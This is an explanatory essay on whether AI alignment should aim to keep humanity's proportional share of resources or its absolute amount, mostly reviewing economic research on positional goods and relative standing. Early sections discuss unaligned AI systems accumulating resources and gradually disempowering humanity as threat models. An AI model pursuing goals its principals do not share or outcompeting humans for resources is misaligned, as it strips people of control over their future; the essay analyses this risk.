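# Relative standing and humanity's share of resources as a goal for AI alignment

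## What is the argument from relative standing to preserving humanity's share?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what the people directing them want. Researchers usually pose the problem for one system at a time, but a similar problem arises for humanity as a whole. If some AI systems come to hold their own resources and pursue goals that no human shares, how much of the world should people aim to keep? One answer is a proportional share, meaning a fraction of all resources or influence, whatever the total. Another is an absolute amount, regardless of what anyone else holds. The two aims can conflict because a small fraction of a very rich world may be more than the whole of a poor one.

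One possible reason to preserve humanity's share comes from the economics of status. On this view, much of what people want is relative, including esteem, wealth compared with others', and a strong position among rivals. Growing richer would then do little to make up for others owning most of the world. Whether this reasoning works depends on whom people compare themselves with, how one measures standing, and whether such wishes deserve any weight in deciding what AI should serve.

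### Christiano's 99% case

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the share goal in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its human principals do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will go to things humans like. Christiano meant this in expectation, or on average across possible outcomes, so a 99% chance of everything would satisfy the hope as well as a guaranteed 99% would.

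The hope that humanity can keep its share rests on symmetry. Suppose an AI holds 1% of all resources, and humans divide the rest among 99 groups that each hold as much as the AI and gain influence as effectively as it does. The hundred holders are then alike in every relevant way, so each can expect a hundredth of the total. Jessica Taylor had already proved a similar result, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, for games whose payoffs always add to one.

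The difficulty lies in the words "as effectively". An unaligned AI may have one fixed goal and gather only what serves it. People do not yet know what they will want in the distant future, so they need flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that this need does not put them at a disadvantage. It means that for any plan an unaligned AI could follow to shape the long run, a group of humans of similar size has a matching plan that would win them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where one player adopts a strategy that the other could have used. The humans' own AI systems do not need to watch their rival, provided they can search for plans as well as it can.

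The assumption can fail in several ways. People have to stay alive and sane while they compete, so a rival without those needs could threaten extinction and have little to fear from the same threat. It may also be easier to build AI systems and institutions for a goal that is simple to check than for the complicated mix of things people care about. Christiano discussed about ten such problems and still thought the assumption mostly true, but one later reviewer found his list persuasive evidence that it is mostly false.

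Even if humans can keep their share, it does not follow that they should aim to. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, made a similar point. He distinguished the claim that humans could capture a similar amount of influence from the stronger claim that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome, which also depends on what the universe and human values are like. He thought that people, himself included, conflated the two claims, and he suggested using separate terms.

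Christiano has a reason for counting in fractions that has nothing to do with standing. He thinks present decisions hardly alter how much there will eventually be to divide. What a civilisation can reach in the long run depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody can yet influence, and settling space a few decades sooner would add little on an astronomical timescale. Extinction aside, decisions made now mostly change how much weight each set of preferences will carry. Write *A* for the amount humanity holds, *s* for its share and *R* for the total, so that

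*A* = *s* × *R*.

If nobody's choices affect *R*, raising *s* is the only way to raise *A*, so the same acts serve both aims. Someone who cared only about the amount, and not about what anyone else had, could therefore adopt the 99% goal.

Over shorter periods *R* is not fixed. Christiano's earlier post *Machine intelligence and capital* contains a model of growth that he called naive and empirically untenable, but it helps to show when a group's share of resources can fall while the amount it holds rises. In the model, people and organisations use today's resources to produce most of tomorrow's, and by default whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones. If every holding grows at the same rate, the total rises and no share changes. Suppose instead, for illustration, that human holdings start at 99% of the total and grow by 2% a year, while AI holdings start at 1% and grow by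 10%. After about 61 years the two are equal. Humanity's share has fallen from 99% to about 50%, but humans are more than three times as rich as at the start.

### Absolute and relative values

Whether those 61 years were good for people depends on what they value. Satisfying an absolute value, such as having enough to eat, being free from pain or living in a warm house, depends only on what a person has, while satisfying a relative value depends on how a person's holdings compare with other people's.

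John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of their fellows, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them makes them feel superior to their fellows. He predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold within a century. He expected this growth to satisfy the absolute needs, perhaps sooner than anyone supposed, but thought the relative ones might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

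Keynes's relative needs are a narrow case of relative values, because he meant only the wish for superiority. People who want to keep up with their neighbours, or who want everyone to be equal, also have relative values. Keynes also described only comparisons between humans, and his essay does not discuss how people would feel about being poorer than a machine.

Economists and philosophers use a related term, positional good, for a good whose worth to its owner depends on how much of it others have. A place in a queue is an example. If a baker has ten loaves left and sells one to each customer, a place is worth having only when fewer than ten people are in front. Devon Cass, a philosopher at Nova University of Lisbon, traces the idea to the economist Fred Hirsch and adds the qualification "at least in part", because most positional goods also have uses that don't depend on comparison. In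 *More on Positional Goods* (2004), Harry Brighouse gave the definition that he and Adam Swift had adopted, on which the absolute value of the good to its possessor depends on the possessor's place in the distribution. Neither definition mentions envy or pride, and a person can lose by dropping back in the queue without caring who is ahead.

A reference group is the set of people or agents with whom someone compares themselves, and a change of group can reverse their judgment of how well they are doing. A nurse whose pay has risen by a tenth may feel well off compared with her old classmates but badly off compared with the surgeons at her hospital. Since the 1940s, social psychologists have treated a person's sense of their own status as depending on the group they compare themselves with. The argument for preserving humanity's share therefore depends on whether people's reference groups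 include AI systems, or could come to include them.

### Two worlds

A simplified example shows the difference between the two kinds of value. In world 1, humans hold all 1,000 units of resources. In world 2, humans hold 1% of 1,000,000 units.

| | Total resources | Humans hold | AI systems hold | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| World 2 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |

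World 2 is better in absolute terms because humans have ten times as much, but world 1 is better by share because humans' share is a hundred times larger. The units measure real resources that people can use, so the figures for world 2 already account for any rise in prices that the AI systems' spending might cause. The example doesn't specify how humans divide their resources among themselves.

World 2 resembles a possible future that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls relative disempowerment, in which humans keep significant wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but progressively lose relative economic influence. Human labour's share of output tends towards zero, and people live on returns to capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income. The economy thrives by the usual measures, and this prosperity may hide the shift in power.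 The paper contrasts this with absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in an apparently wealthy economy. In that case *s* has fallen so far that *A* falls too, and the harm is clear without a theory of relative values.

A more recent paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), also allows for a future in which humans are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It adds the condition that they have no realistic way to regain that influence. Its scale of influence runs from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong effective influence, and does not measure share of resources. Humans who owned 1% of everything might still score high if they controlled the institutions that mattered, while humans who owned most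 of it might score low if they could no longer direct its use.

### The argument step by step

Someone who prefers world 1 on grounds of relative standing needs several separate claims:

1. Much of what people value is relative.
2. The relevant comparison includes AI systems, or other rivals outside humanity, as well as other people.
3. Humanity's proportional share measures its standing in that comparison.
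4. Wishes for such standing should count in choosing what AI serves.
5. So humanity's share matters more than the amount it holds.

The evidence that people care about relative position comes from comparisons among humans, so the argument needs its claim about AI systems. If the move from world 1 to world 2 multiplies every person's holdings by ten, a woman who owned twice the human average in world 1 still owns twice the human average in world 2. If her reference group includes only other people, her standing has not changed, and her relative values give her no reason to regret the move.

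If a person does compare herself with AI systems, humanity's share of resources is one of several ways to measure her standing. She might care about her rank in wealth instead. If she would be poorer than every AI system whether humanity held 1% of resources or 10%, the larger share would not improve her rank relative to them.

Whether such wishes should count is a moral question, so a survey of what people want cannot settle it. If each human's holding changes in proportion to humanity's total, choosing world 1 leaves everyone with a tenth of what they could have had, in order to avoid being outdone. Someone may accept that people feel this way and still deny that an aligned AI should act on it, just as a parent may refuse to break one child's present to make it equal to another's.

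Another problem is that the premises, if true, show only that share matters. Whether it matters *more* than the amount depends on how strong the relative values are and how much growth is possible. For a rough illustration, count a tenfold rise as one step up and a tenfold fall as one step down. Going from world 1 to world 2 takes humans one step up in amount and two steps down in share, so a person prefers world 1 if a step in share counts for more than half as much as a step in amount. Now suppose the total in world 2 is a billion units, with the human share still at 1%. Humans then hold 10 million units, which is four steps up from world 1, and the same person would prefer world 1 only if a step in share counted for more than twice as much as a step in amount. The premise that much of what people value is relative is too vague to settle which world a person would prefer in either case.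 Economists' models of status are useful here mainly because they quantify how strong relative values are.

Christiano's post does not make the argument from relative standing. Christiano values influence as a flexible means to whatever people turn out to want. He measures it as a fraction because he expects the long-run total to be much the same whatever anyone does now. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a growing total, and they regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if the quality of life never falls below its present level, because humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards ends it chooses. This is a concern about lost potential and control, which someone indifferent to status could share.

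When judging world 2, someone who values share only for what it can secure should take the 10,000 units if they are sure that 10,000 would secure more of what people want than 1,000 would. But someone who values the standing itself may refuse the trade even if they are equally sure.

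## How do economists model the wish for relative standing?

### From Veblen to Frank

Keynes suggested in 1930 that relative needs might be insatiable. The American economist Thorstein Veblen had already argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that growth could never satisfy them. He thought that people accumulate wealth mainly to outdo one another. To have any peace of mind, a person needs to own about as much as those "with whom he is accustomed to class himself", and he is very pleased to own more. But he soon gets used to each new standard and starts comparing again from there. If people wanted only food and physical comfort, industry might some day produce enough, but neither growth nor a fairer distribution of wealth can make everyone richer than everyone else.

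Veblen also mentioned motives other than rivalry, such as comfort, security and the power that wealth brings, and he allowed that physical want might dominate for a time among the poorest labourers. He thought people who wanted esteem for their wealth had to display it, and economists still use his term "conspicuous consumption" for spending meant to display wealth.

In 1949 another American economist, James Duesenberry, applied the idea of comparison to saving. Under his relative income hypothesis, the fraction of its income that a family saves depends on its position in its local comparison group and on the most it has consumed in the past. This reconciles two facts that seem to conflict. At any one time rich families save a larger fraction of their income than poor ones, but when a whole country gets richer its savings rate stays roughly constant. A family that gets richer alone moves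 up within its group and saves a larger fraction of its income, but if its neighbours get richer too, its position and the fraction it saves stay the same.

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the Cornell economist Robert Frank complained that the leading macroeconomics textbooks no longer mentioned Duesenberry's theory, although he thought it fitted the evidence better than the theories that replaced it. His example was that black families saved more than white families with the same income. Duesenberry's theory can explain this if black families compared themselves mostly with other black families, who were poorer on average, because the same income would then give them a higher relative position. The example is not conclusive, because differences in wealth or access to credit might produce the same pattern.

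In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy from the positional economy. In the material economy, the supply of goods such as shoes can grow indefinitely as people use more materials or get more out of them. The positional economy covers goods, services, jobs and other social relationships that are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or liable to get worse through crowding as more people use them (definition quoted by his son Donald in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*). For example, a country has only one head of government at a time, and a quiet road is no longer quiet once everyone drives on it.

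In the part of the book called *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. As these desires become more important, extra output does less to satisfy people. He compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), takes its title from this image.

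Many goods belong partly to both economies. Donald Hirsch gives the example of education, which makes a workforce more productive but also helps employers choose people for the best jobs. If every applicant spends another year at university, they may all become more productive, but the extra certificates do not create more of the best jobs.

Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected to what he took to be Hirsch's central claim, that growth is only a rise in the price of scarce positional goods. The division between the material and positional economies doesn't depend on this claim, because it allows growth to bring real gains in the material economy. But Hirsch's category of positional goods also includes goods that people want for reasons other than status. A lakeside house is positional in his sense because space on the shore is limited, even if the owner doesn't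 care who goes without. Schneider (2007), in *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods*, found that later economists, including Frank, each redefined the term to suit their own argument.

Frank calls a good positional if people's judgment of it depends heavily on what others have, and nonpositional if it depends on this only a little. His *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985) formally models how people choose between the two kinds. Visibility is one reason some goods are more positional than others, since people know what cars their acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy.

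In the 2005 paper, Frank illustrated the difference with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000. Frank said that most people choose the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of holiday when others have six and two weeks when others have one, and most people choose the four weeks. So the same people can care a great deal about relative position in housing and much less about it in holidays.

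### Ratio, difference and rank

To put standing into an equation, economists have to define what counts as being ahead. They mostly use a person's consumption divided by the reference group's average, consumption minus that average, or the person's rank. These measures can disagree. Suppose a woman consumes 4 units and her reference group is four other people who consume 2, 5, 7 and 10, an average of 6.

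| | Her consumption | Others' average | Ratio | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | −2 | 4th of 5 |
| Only the richest gains, from 10 to 18 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | −4 | 4th of 5 |
| Everyone's consumption doubles | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | −4 | 4th of 5 |

When only the richest person gains, the woman falls behind as measured by ratio and by difference, but she keeps her rank. When everyone's consumption doubles, her ratio stays the same but the difference doubles.

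*Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) splits this difference into two parts, one for the people ahead of someone and one for the people behind. In the first row of the table, three people are ahead of the woman by 1, 3 and 6 units, which averages 2.5 over the group of four. One person is 2 units behind her, which averages 0.5 over the same group. Her difference from the average is therefore 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. If each unit ahead pleases her as much as each unit behind hurts her, only the average matters. But she might compare herself only with the people ahead of her, or she might dislike being ahead as well as being behind, which economists call inequity aversion.

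Neither theory nor evidence clearly favours one of the three measures. In the usual rank models, spending by the rich has no effect on people below them, but Hopkins cites studies that found such an effect. He knew of only one direct test of rank against distance, and it favoured a mixture of both. In *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) report that the ratio explained people's answers better than the difference in one simple test, but thought the question needed more research.

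### The degree of positionality

The degree of positionality is the fraction of the benefit of a little extra consumption that comes from improved standing. Let *c* be a person's consumption, *r* her standing and *v*(*c*, *r*) her utility, which is economists' measure of how well her preferences are satisfied. An extra unit of consumption raises utility directly by ∂*v*/∂*c*. It also raises her standing, which adds (∂*v*/∂*r*) × (∂*r*/∂*c*). Alpizar and colleagues define the degree of positionality as the second amount divided by the sum of the two:

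degree = (∂*v*/∂*r* × ∂*r*/∂*c*) / (∂*v*/∂*c* + ∂*v*/∂*r* × ∂*r*/∂*c*).

If the degree is 0, she cares only about what she has. If it is 1, she cares only about how it compares.

A simple model shows what the values in between mean. Let *ĉ* be the average consumption of the others in her reference group, and let her utility be

*u* = ln *c* − γ ln *ĉ*.

The natural logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of consumption worth the same amount, whether the person starts rich or poor. One can rewrite the model as

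*u* = (1 − γ) ln *c* + γ ln(*c*/*ĉ*),

which separates her absolute consumption from her ratio to the average. An extra unit of consumption adds (1 − γ)/*c* through the absolute part and γ/*c* through the ratio, so the degree of positionality is exactly γ. The table gives the change in her utility when consumption doubles.

| Who doubles their consumption | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
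| Only she does | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Everyone does | +0.69 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Only the others do | 0 | −0.35 | −0.69 |

With γ = 0.5, growth that everyone shares is worth half as much to her as getting richer alone, and she is worse off when others get richer and she doesn't. Shared growth becomes worthless to her only when γ reaches 1.

Researchers can estimate γ by offering people a choice between imaginary societies. Alpizar and colleagues give the example of one society where a person earns $2,500 a month and the average is $3,000, and another where the person earns $2,040 and the average is $2,000. Someone who finds the two equally good has

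γ = ln(2,500/2,040) / ln(3,000/2,000) ≈ 0.50.

Anyone who prefers the first society has a lower γ, and anyone who prefers the second has a higher one. Repeating the choice with different incomes narrows the range. The answer depends slightly on how standing is measured, since the difference form gives 0.46 (460/1,000) for the same choice.

The degree for income is the average of the degrees for the things people buy, weighted by the fraction of income they spend on each. For example, if someone spends 40% of her income on goods with a degree of 0.6 and the rest on goods with a degree of 0.2, her degree for income is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. So if only relative income mattered, every good would need a degree of 1, including goods that nobody else ever sees.

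The model also sharpens the earlier choice between world 1 and world 2. Suppose someone measures standing by humanity's share of all resources. Going from world 1 to world 2 multiplies the amount humans hold by 10 and divides their share by 100, so her utility changes by

(1 − γ) ln 10 − γ ln 100 = (1 − 3γ) ln 10.

She prefers world 1 only if γ is above one third. If the total in world 2 is a billion units instead, γ has to be above two thirds. Estimates of γ from comparisons between people may be too high for this purpose, since someone might care less about AI systems' holdings than about her neighbours'.

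### Positional externalities and arms races

A positional externality is the loss that one person's gain causes others by lowering their relative standing. The same model gives its size. Suppose a group has *n* people who all consume the same amount, *c*, and one of them increases her consumption by a small amount, *x*. Her utility rises by about *x*/*c*. For each of the other *n* − 1 people, everyone else's average consumption rises by *x*/(*n* − 1), which lowers that person's utility by about γ*x*/((*n* − 1)*c*). Their losses add up to γ*x*/*c*, or γ times her gain. With γ = 0.5, the others together lose half of what she gains, however large the group, though in a large group each person's loss may be too small to notice.

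Because a buyer does not bear the losses in standing that her purchase imposes on others, she may buy more of a positional good than would be best for the group. Frank compares the result to an arms race, in which rival countries give up domestic consumption to buy more weapons and end up no safer.

A small example makes the process visible. Suppose everyone has 100 units to divide between housing, *h*, and holidays, and judges a house by its size minus half the average size of other people's houses, *ĥ*. Nobody cares how much holiday the others take. Let each person's utility be

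*u* = ln(*h* − ½*ĥ*) + ln(100 − *h*).

If everyone spends 50 on housing, each has a utility of 7.13, the highest level they can all reach together. But when average spending is *ĥ*, a person does best by spending 50 + *ĥ*/4, so each would rather spend 62.5. Doing so alone raises a person's utility to 7.25, while staying at 50 when everyone else moves to 62.5 lowers it to 6.84. Once everyone has moved, each wants to spend about 65.6, then 66.4, and so on until spending settles at 66.7 and everyone's utility has fallen to 7.01. They have bigger houses and shorter holidays, and all would prefer to go back to 50, but no one can do better by cutting back alone.

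This waste can occur even when people don't raise their spending in response to others'. If satisfaction from housing followed the logarithmic ratio model with γ = 0.5, each person would spend 50 on it regardless of what others spent, but everyone would be better off if they all spent about 33.

Spending is distorted because people care more about position in housing than in holidays. Frank points out that countries would have no arms race if falling behind in domestic consumption troubled them as much as falling behind in weapons. In the example, if people judged holidays as they judge houses, each would have as much reason to add a day of holiday as to add a bigger room, and everyone would stay at 50. Strong relative values therefore need not distort how people divide their spending, if they are equally strong for everything.

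Frank thinks arms races of this kind have spread down the income scale in the United States. When top earners build larger houses, people just below them want larger houses too, and so on down the scale. He calls this an expenditure cascade. The median newly built house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, and he thought conventional theories could explain less than half of that increase from the growth of median income. Cheaper credit or a change in what builders offered might account for some of the increase. The explanation also requires people to compare themselves with those above them and care about the size of the gap, because in a model where they care only about rank, a larger mansion at the top changes nothing for families in the middle.

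Hopkins finds that limiting conspicuous spending to the best level for the group can make everyone better off if people enjoy being ahead as well as dislike being behind. If they only dislike being behind, the rich suffer little from competitive spending, and the limit makes them worse off. He compares them to a factory that pollutes a river but bears none of the harm downstream.

Frank favours taxes that discourage positional spending. In *Assume the Positional* (2006), Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein accept that positional goods are scarce but argue that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. Frank himself describes one such mechanism in his work on wages. People who care a lot about being near the top of their workplace can take jobs among less productive colleagues and accept lower pay than their output would justify. The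 firm can then pay those colleagues more than their output would justify, to compensate them for their lower rank.

### When one person's gain must be another's loss

Even with such payments, nobody can create more high ranks within a group. In a group of five, the ranks are always 1 to 5, so if someone rises from fourth to third, someone else has to drop to fourth. If everyone values each place equally and cares about nothing else, the group's total utility is the same whatever anyone does. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game, or a zero-sum game if one measures only gains and losses.

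Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, studied a model in which people care about their rank in the consumption of one positional good, as well as getting utility from what they consume. Everyone spends more on that good than is efficient. If the society gets richer, almost everyone spends even more on it, and utility at any given income is lower than before, because someone whose income has stayed the same now has a lower rank and has to spend more to defend it. The result doesn't imply that growth makes everyone worse off, since most people's incomes have risen.

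With mixed preferences, in which people care about both absolute and relative position, the game is no longer constant-sum. In the logarithmic model with γ = 0.5, doubling everyone's consumption leaves every ratio unchanged but raises each person's utility by 0.35. If γ were 1, proportional growth would not change anyone's utility, but total utility would not always be constant. If two people each consume 10, both ratios are 1 and their utilities add up to 0. If one consumes 15 and the other 5, and each compares themselves with the other, the richer gains about 1.10 and the poorer loses the same amount, so the total is still 0. But if they compare themselves with an average that includes themselves, the richer gains only 0.41 and the poorer loses 0.69, so the total falls. One person's gain is always an equal loss to others if people care only about rank and all value each place alike, or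 if they care only about the difference from the others' average and every unit of it counts the same for everyone.

Humanity's share and the AI systems' share add up to 100%, so, as with ranks, one can rise only if the other falls. However, humanity and the AI systems can both gain resources in absolute terms. A person with mixed preferences who compares herself with AI systems could therefore accept a smaller share in return for enough extra resources, and γ determines how much is enough.

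### Comparison with one's own past

Veblen's remark about getting used to each new standard describes a comparison without rivals. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, distinguish judging income against what others have from judging it against what one used to have, which they call habituation. In an example from Frank (1996), *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services*, an income of $50,000 makes someone who used to earn $30,000 feel rich and someone who used to earn $70,000 feel poor.

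Economists model this as habit formation. In the logarithmic model, one can replace the others' average with the person's own consumption a year earlier, written *c*ₜ₋₁:

*u*ₜ = ln *c*ₜ − θ ln *c*ₜ₋₁.

Here θ measures how strongly she judges the present against the past. Suppose θ is 0.5 and both people in Frank's example spend all of the $50,000 they now earn. The one who came up from $30,000 has a utility higher by ½ ln(70/30), or about 0.42, than the one who came down from $70,000. Similarly, in Duesenberry's theory of saving, a family whose income falls saves less to try to keep the living standard it is used to, which is why consumption varies less than income over time.

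Clark and colleagues start from the puzzle that richer people tend to report being happier, yet average happiness has remained constant despite large rises in national income per head. People may be comparing themselves with neighbours who have also grown richer, or they may have got used to their own gains. The flat trend in happiness therefore cannot by itself show how much people care about relative standing.

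Which of the two is at work matters for humanity's share. Habit gives people a reason to avoid a decline in their own holdings, and keeping humanity's share fixed does not prevent such a decline. In the earlier growth example, human holdings rise by 2% a year for 61 years while humanity's share falls from 99% to about 50%. Someone who compares herself only with her own past, and whose holdings grow at the same rate as humanity's, is slightly better off each year and has no reason to regret the falling share. If humanity instead keeps 99% of a total that shrinks by a third, and her holdings shrink in proportion, she has to live on much less than she is used to.

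Habit makes world 2 less attractive than it first looks. With θ = 0.5, a person whose consumption rises tenfold gains 2.30 in the first year. A year later she is used to it, and the gain has fallen to 1.15. It then stays there as long as her consumption stays at its new level, however much the AI systems hold.

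## How much of what people value is relative?

Whether someone prefers world 1 or world 2 depends on γ, their degree of positionality. In the logarithmic model, someone who gives AI systems' wealth the same weight as other people's wealth prefers world 1 only if their γ is above one third. Economists have tried to measure γ for comparisons between people, or at least to show that it isn't zero. They have asked people to choose between imaginary societies, checked whether people with rich neighbours report less happiness, and studied what happens when people find out what others earn. The results suggest values anywhere from 0 to 1, partly because things other than a concern for standing also affect what each method measures.

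### Choices between imaginary societies

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked American students to choose between two worlds for each of several goods. In the first, the student has less of the good but more than other people. In the second, the student has more of it but less than other people. When the good was income, 48% chose the first world.

Answers varied widely across goods. Relative position mattered most to the students for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a second, 2005 survey by the same researchers, in which health and safety were among the least positional matters. People in that survey also chose relative position more often for good things, such as restaurant meals, than for bad things, such as potholes or unpleasant dental work.

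Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between one week of holiday when others had none and two weeks when others had four on average. On the difference measure, a person prefers the single week only if their degree is above (2 − 1)/(4 − 0) = 0.25. Only 20% chose it, so about 80% had a degree below 0.25 for holidays.

Alpizar and colleagues narrowed the range by repeating the choice with different amounts. They asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to imagine a grandchild and pick the society in which the grandchild would be most content. They told the students that prices were the same in both societies. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average was always 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000 in the seventh. The further it fell before a student switched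 to A, the higher that student's γ. The researchers asked about a grandchild to help students set aside their own circumstances, although some may have answered based on what they thought makes people in general content.

The researchers excluded the roughly 13.5% of students who contradicted themselves. Among the rest, the mean degree for income was 0.45, or 0.40 if one measures standing by difference instead of ratio. So on average, a little under half the benefit of a small rise in income came from improved standing.

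But few students were close to that average. About 44% had a degree below 0.125, while 31% chose society B every time, which implies a degree of 1 or more. The median degree was only about 0.3, assuming students were spread evenly within each band of answers.

In the last question, the students who always chose B preferred an income of 200,000 colones where the average was 240,000 over an income of 300,000 where the average was 360,000. This is odd because both incomes are five sixths of the average, so the grandchild loses a third of her income and her ratio doesn't improve. The choice makes sense for someone who cares about the gap in colones between her income and the average, which shrinks from 60,000 to 40,000. Someone who cares only about the ratio would be indifferent and might pick B anyway. Alpizar and colleagues also suggested that some students were following a simple rule to save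 effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status.

The students then answered similar questions about four goods that the grandchild's employer would provide. The last column below leaves out students who always chose A or always chose B across all four goods.

| | Mean degree | Students below 0.25 | Students above 0.75 | Mean without one-sided students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
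| Housing | 0.56 | 33% | 47% | 0.63 |
| Cars | 0.55 | 32% | 43% | 0.60 |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 51% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Holidays | 0.41 | 51% | 31% | 0.38 |

The more visible goods are more positional, as Frank expected, but the difference is smaller than his examples suggest. Even for housing the value is well below 1, so the size of the house itself still matters, and for holidays it is well above 0. Alpizar and colleagues point out that a questionnaire makes every good equally visible, so the 0.41 for insurance is probably too high.

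The differences between goods also determine the tax needed to correct the distortion in spending. If holidays are untaxed, the right tax on another good is its degree minus the degree for holidays, divided by one minus its own degree. This comes to (0.55 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.55), or about 31% of the production price, for cars and zero for insurance.

The two surveys had different results for holidays. About half of the Costa Rican students gave positional answers, compared with only 20% of the Americans at nearly the same threshold. The samples and the wording differed, but so did the sacrifice required to be ahead. The Costa Ricans could put their grandchild above the average by giving up two days of holiday out of 20, while the Americans had to give up one week out of two. The model treats these sacrifices as equivalent, but people may be willing to give up a little for position but not a lot.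 If so, surveys about small sacrifices will overestimate how many people would choose world 1, where humans have only a tenth of what they would have in world 2.

Students may also be a poor guide to everyone else. In Costa Rica, law students were about 19 percentage points more likely than students of science, technology and other subjects to have a degree of positionality above 0.75 for income, and women were about 15 points more likely than men. Yet Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found no significant effect of gender.

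A more basic objection is that people may not act on such answers. The economist David Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, suggests looking at migration instead. Someone who moves from a poor society to a rich one usually gains absolute wealth but drops in relative position. Friedman says he has no data, but his impression is that far more people move in this direction than the other way. He takes this as evidence that absolute wealth matters more, at least for the choices migrants face.

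Migration is good evidence against a γ of 1, but it is compatible with quite high values. Suppose someone earns the average of 10 units in a poor country and could earn 50 in a rich country where the average is 100. On the logarithmic model, moving changes her utility by

ln(50/10) − γ ln(100/10) = 1.61 − 2.30γ,

so she gains from moving as long as γ is below 0.70. She may also go on comparing herself with people at home, in which case moving improves her standing as well as her income.

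### Neighbours' earnings

Happiness surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on hypothetical choices. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched people's reported well-being to average earnings in their area. He found that among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy.

In principle this method can yield a value for γ. If doubling a person's own income raises her reported happiness by 0.3 points, and doubling her neighbours' income lowers it by 0.1, then γ is one third.

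Such a correlation could also arise because unhappy people move to richer areas, or because people in rich areas have a stricter idea of what counts as "happy". Luttmer had data on the same people over time, including several measures of well-being and behaviour, and concluded that neither explanation accounted for the result.

Neighbours' income can also affect people who have no interest in comparisons. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes four ways it can affect well-being: public goods, the cost of living, expectations of one's own future income, and direct effects, which include both concern for relative income and altruism. Rich neighbours may pay for better parks and schools, but they may also push up rents. Using American survey data from Gallup, the paper finds that higher income among near neighbours goes with greater well-being, while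 higher income across the wider region goes with less. High prices may explain part of a negative effect, and a positive effect may include some envy that is outweighed by benefits such as better schools.

Neighbours may also be the wrong reference group. In the survey behind *Money and Success*, people cared most about their position relative to friends, then parents, then siblings. If someone envies her old friends and hardly knows the people next door, a study of her neighbours will underestimate γ.

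The third of the four channels, expectations of one's own future income, is the basis of what the economist Albert Hirschman called the tunnel effect. He imagined a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel with both lanes stopped. When the other lane starts to move, she is pleased at first, because her own lane will probably move soon. She becomes angry only if her lane stays still. Similarly, a colleague's promotion or a neighbour's new wealth may be good news about one's own prospects. That good news would offset some of the harm from falling behind, so a study that measures the two together will underestimate how much people care about standing.

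A lottery separates envy from expectations about future income, because a neighbour's prize gives people no information about what they will earn themselves. Chance picks the winners, so the comparison also avoids the problem of who chooses to live near whom. Kuhn and co-authors (2011) studied the neighbours of Dutch lottery winners and, according to Card and colleagues, found that people were no less happy when their neighbours won. This counts against reading Luttmer's result as plain envy. However, people may not treat a windfall as a mark of status, and a single prize changes a neighbour's position less than a higher salary every year would.

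### Finding out what others earn

*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2012) tested how people respond to learning what their colleagues earn. In March 2008 the Sacramento Bee put the pay of California's public employees online in a searchable database. The researchers emailed randomly chosen staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site. Several days later they surveyed all employees about their satisfaction and their plans to look for another job. The email could change what people knew about their colleagues' pay, but not their own salaries or who their colleagues were.

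The email raised the fraction of people who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. Only one campus's survey included a question about what people had looked up, and there 87% of the new users had looked up colleagues in their own department. The main analysis compares each of 6,411 people with others of the same type (faculty or staff) in the same department.

Among people who earned less than the median for their group, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of a fifth compared with similar people who had not received it. Most of the effect was in the lowest-paid quarter of each group. People who earned more than the median did not become more satisfied or less likely to look for another job.

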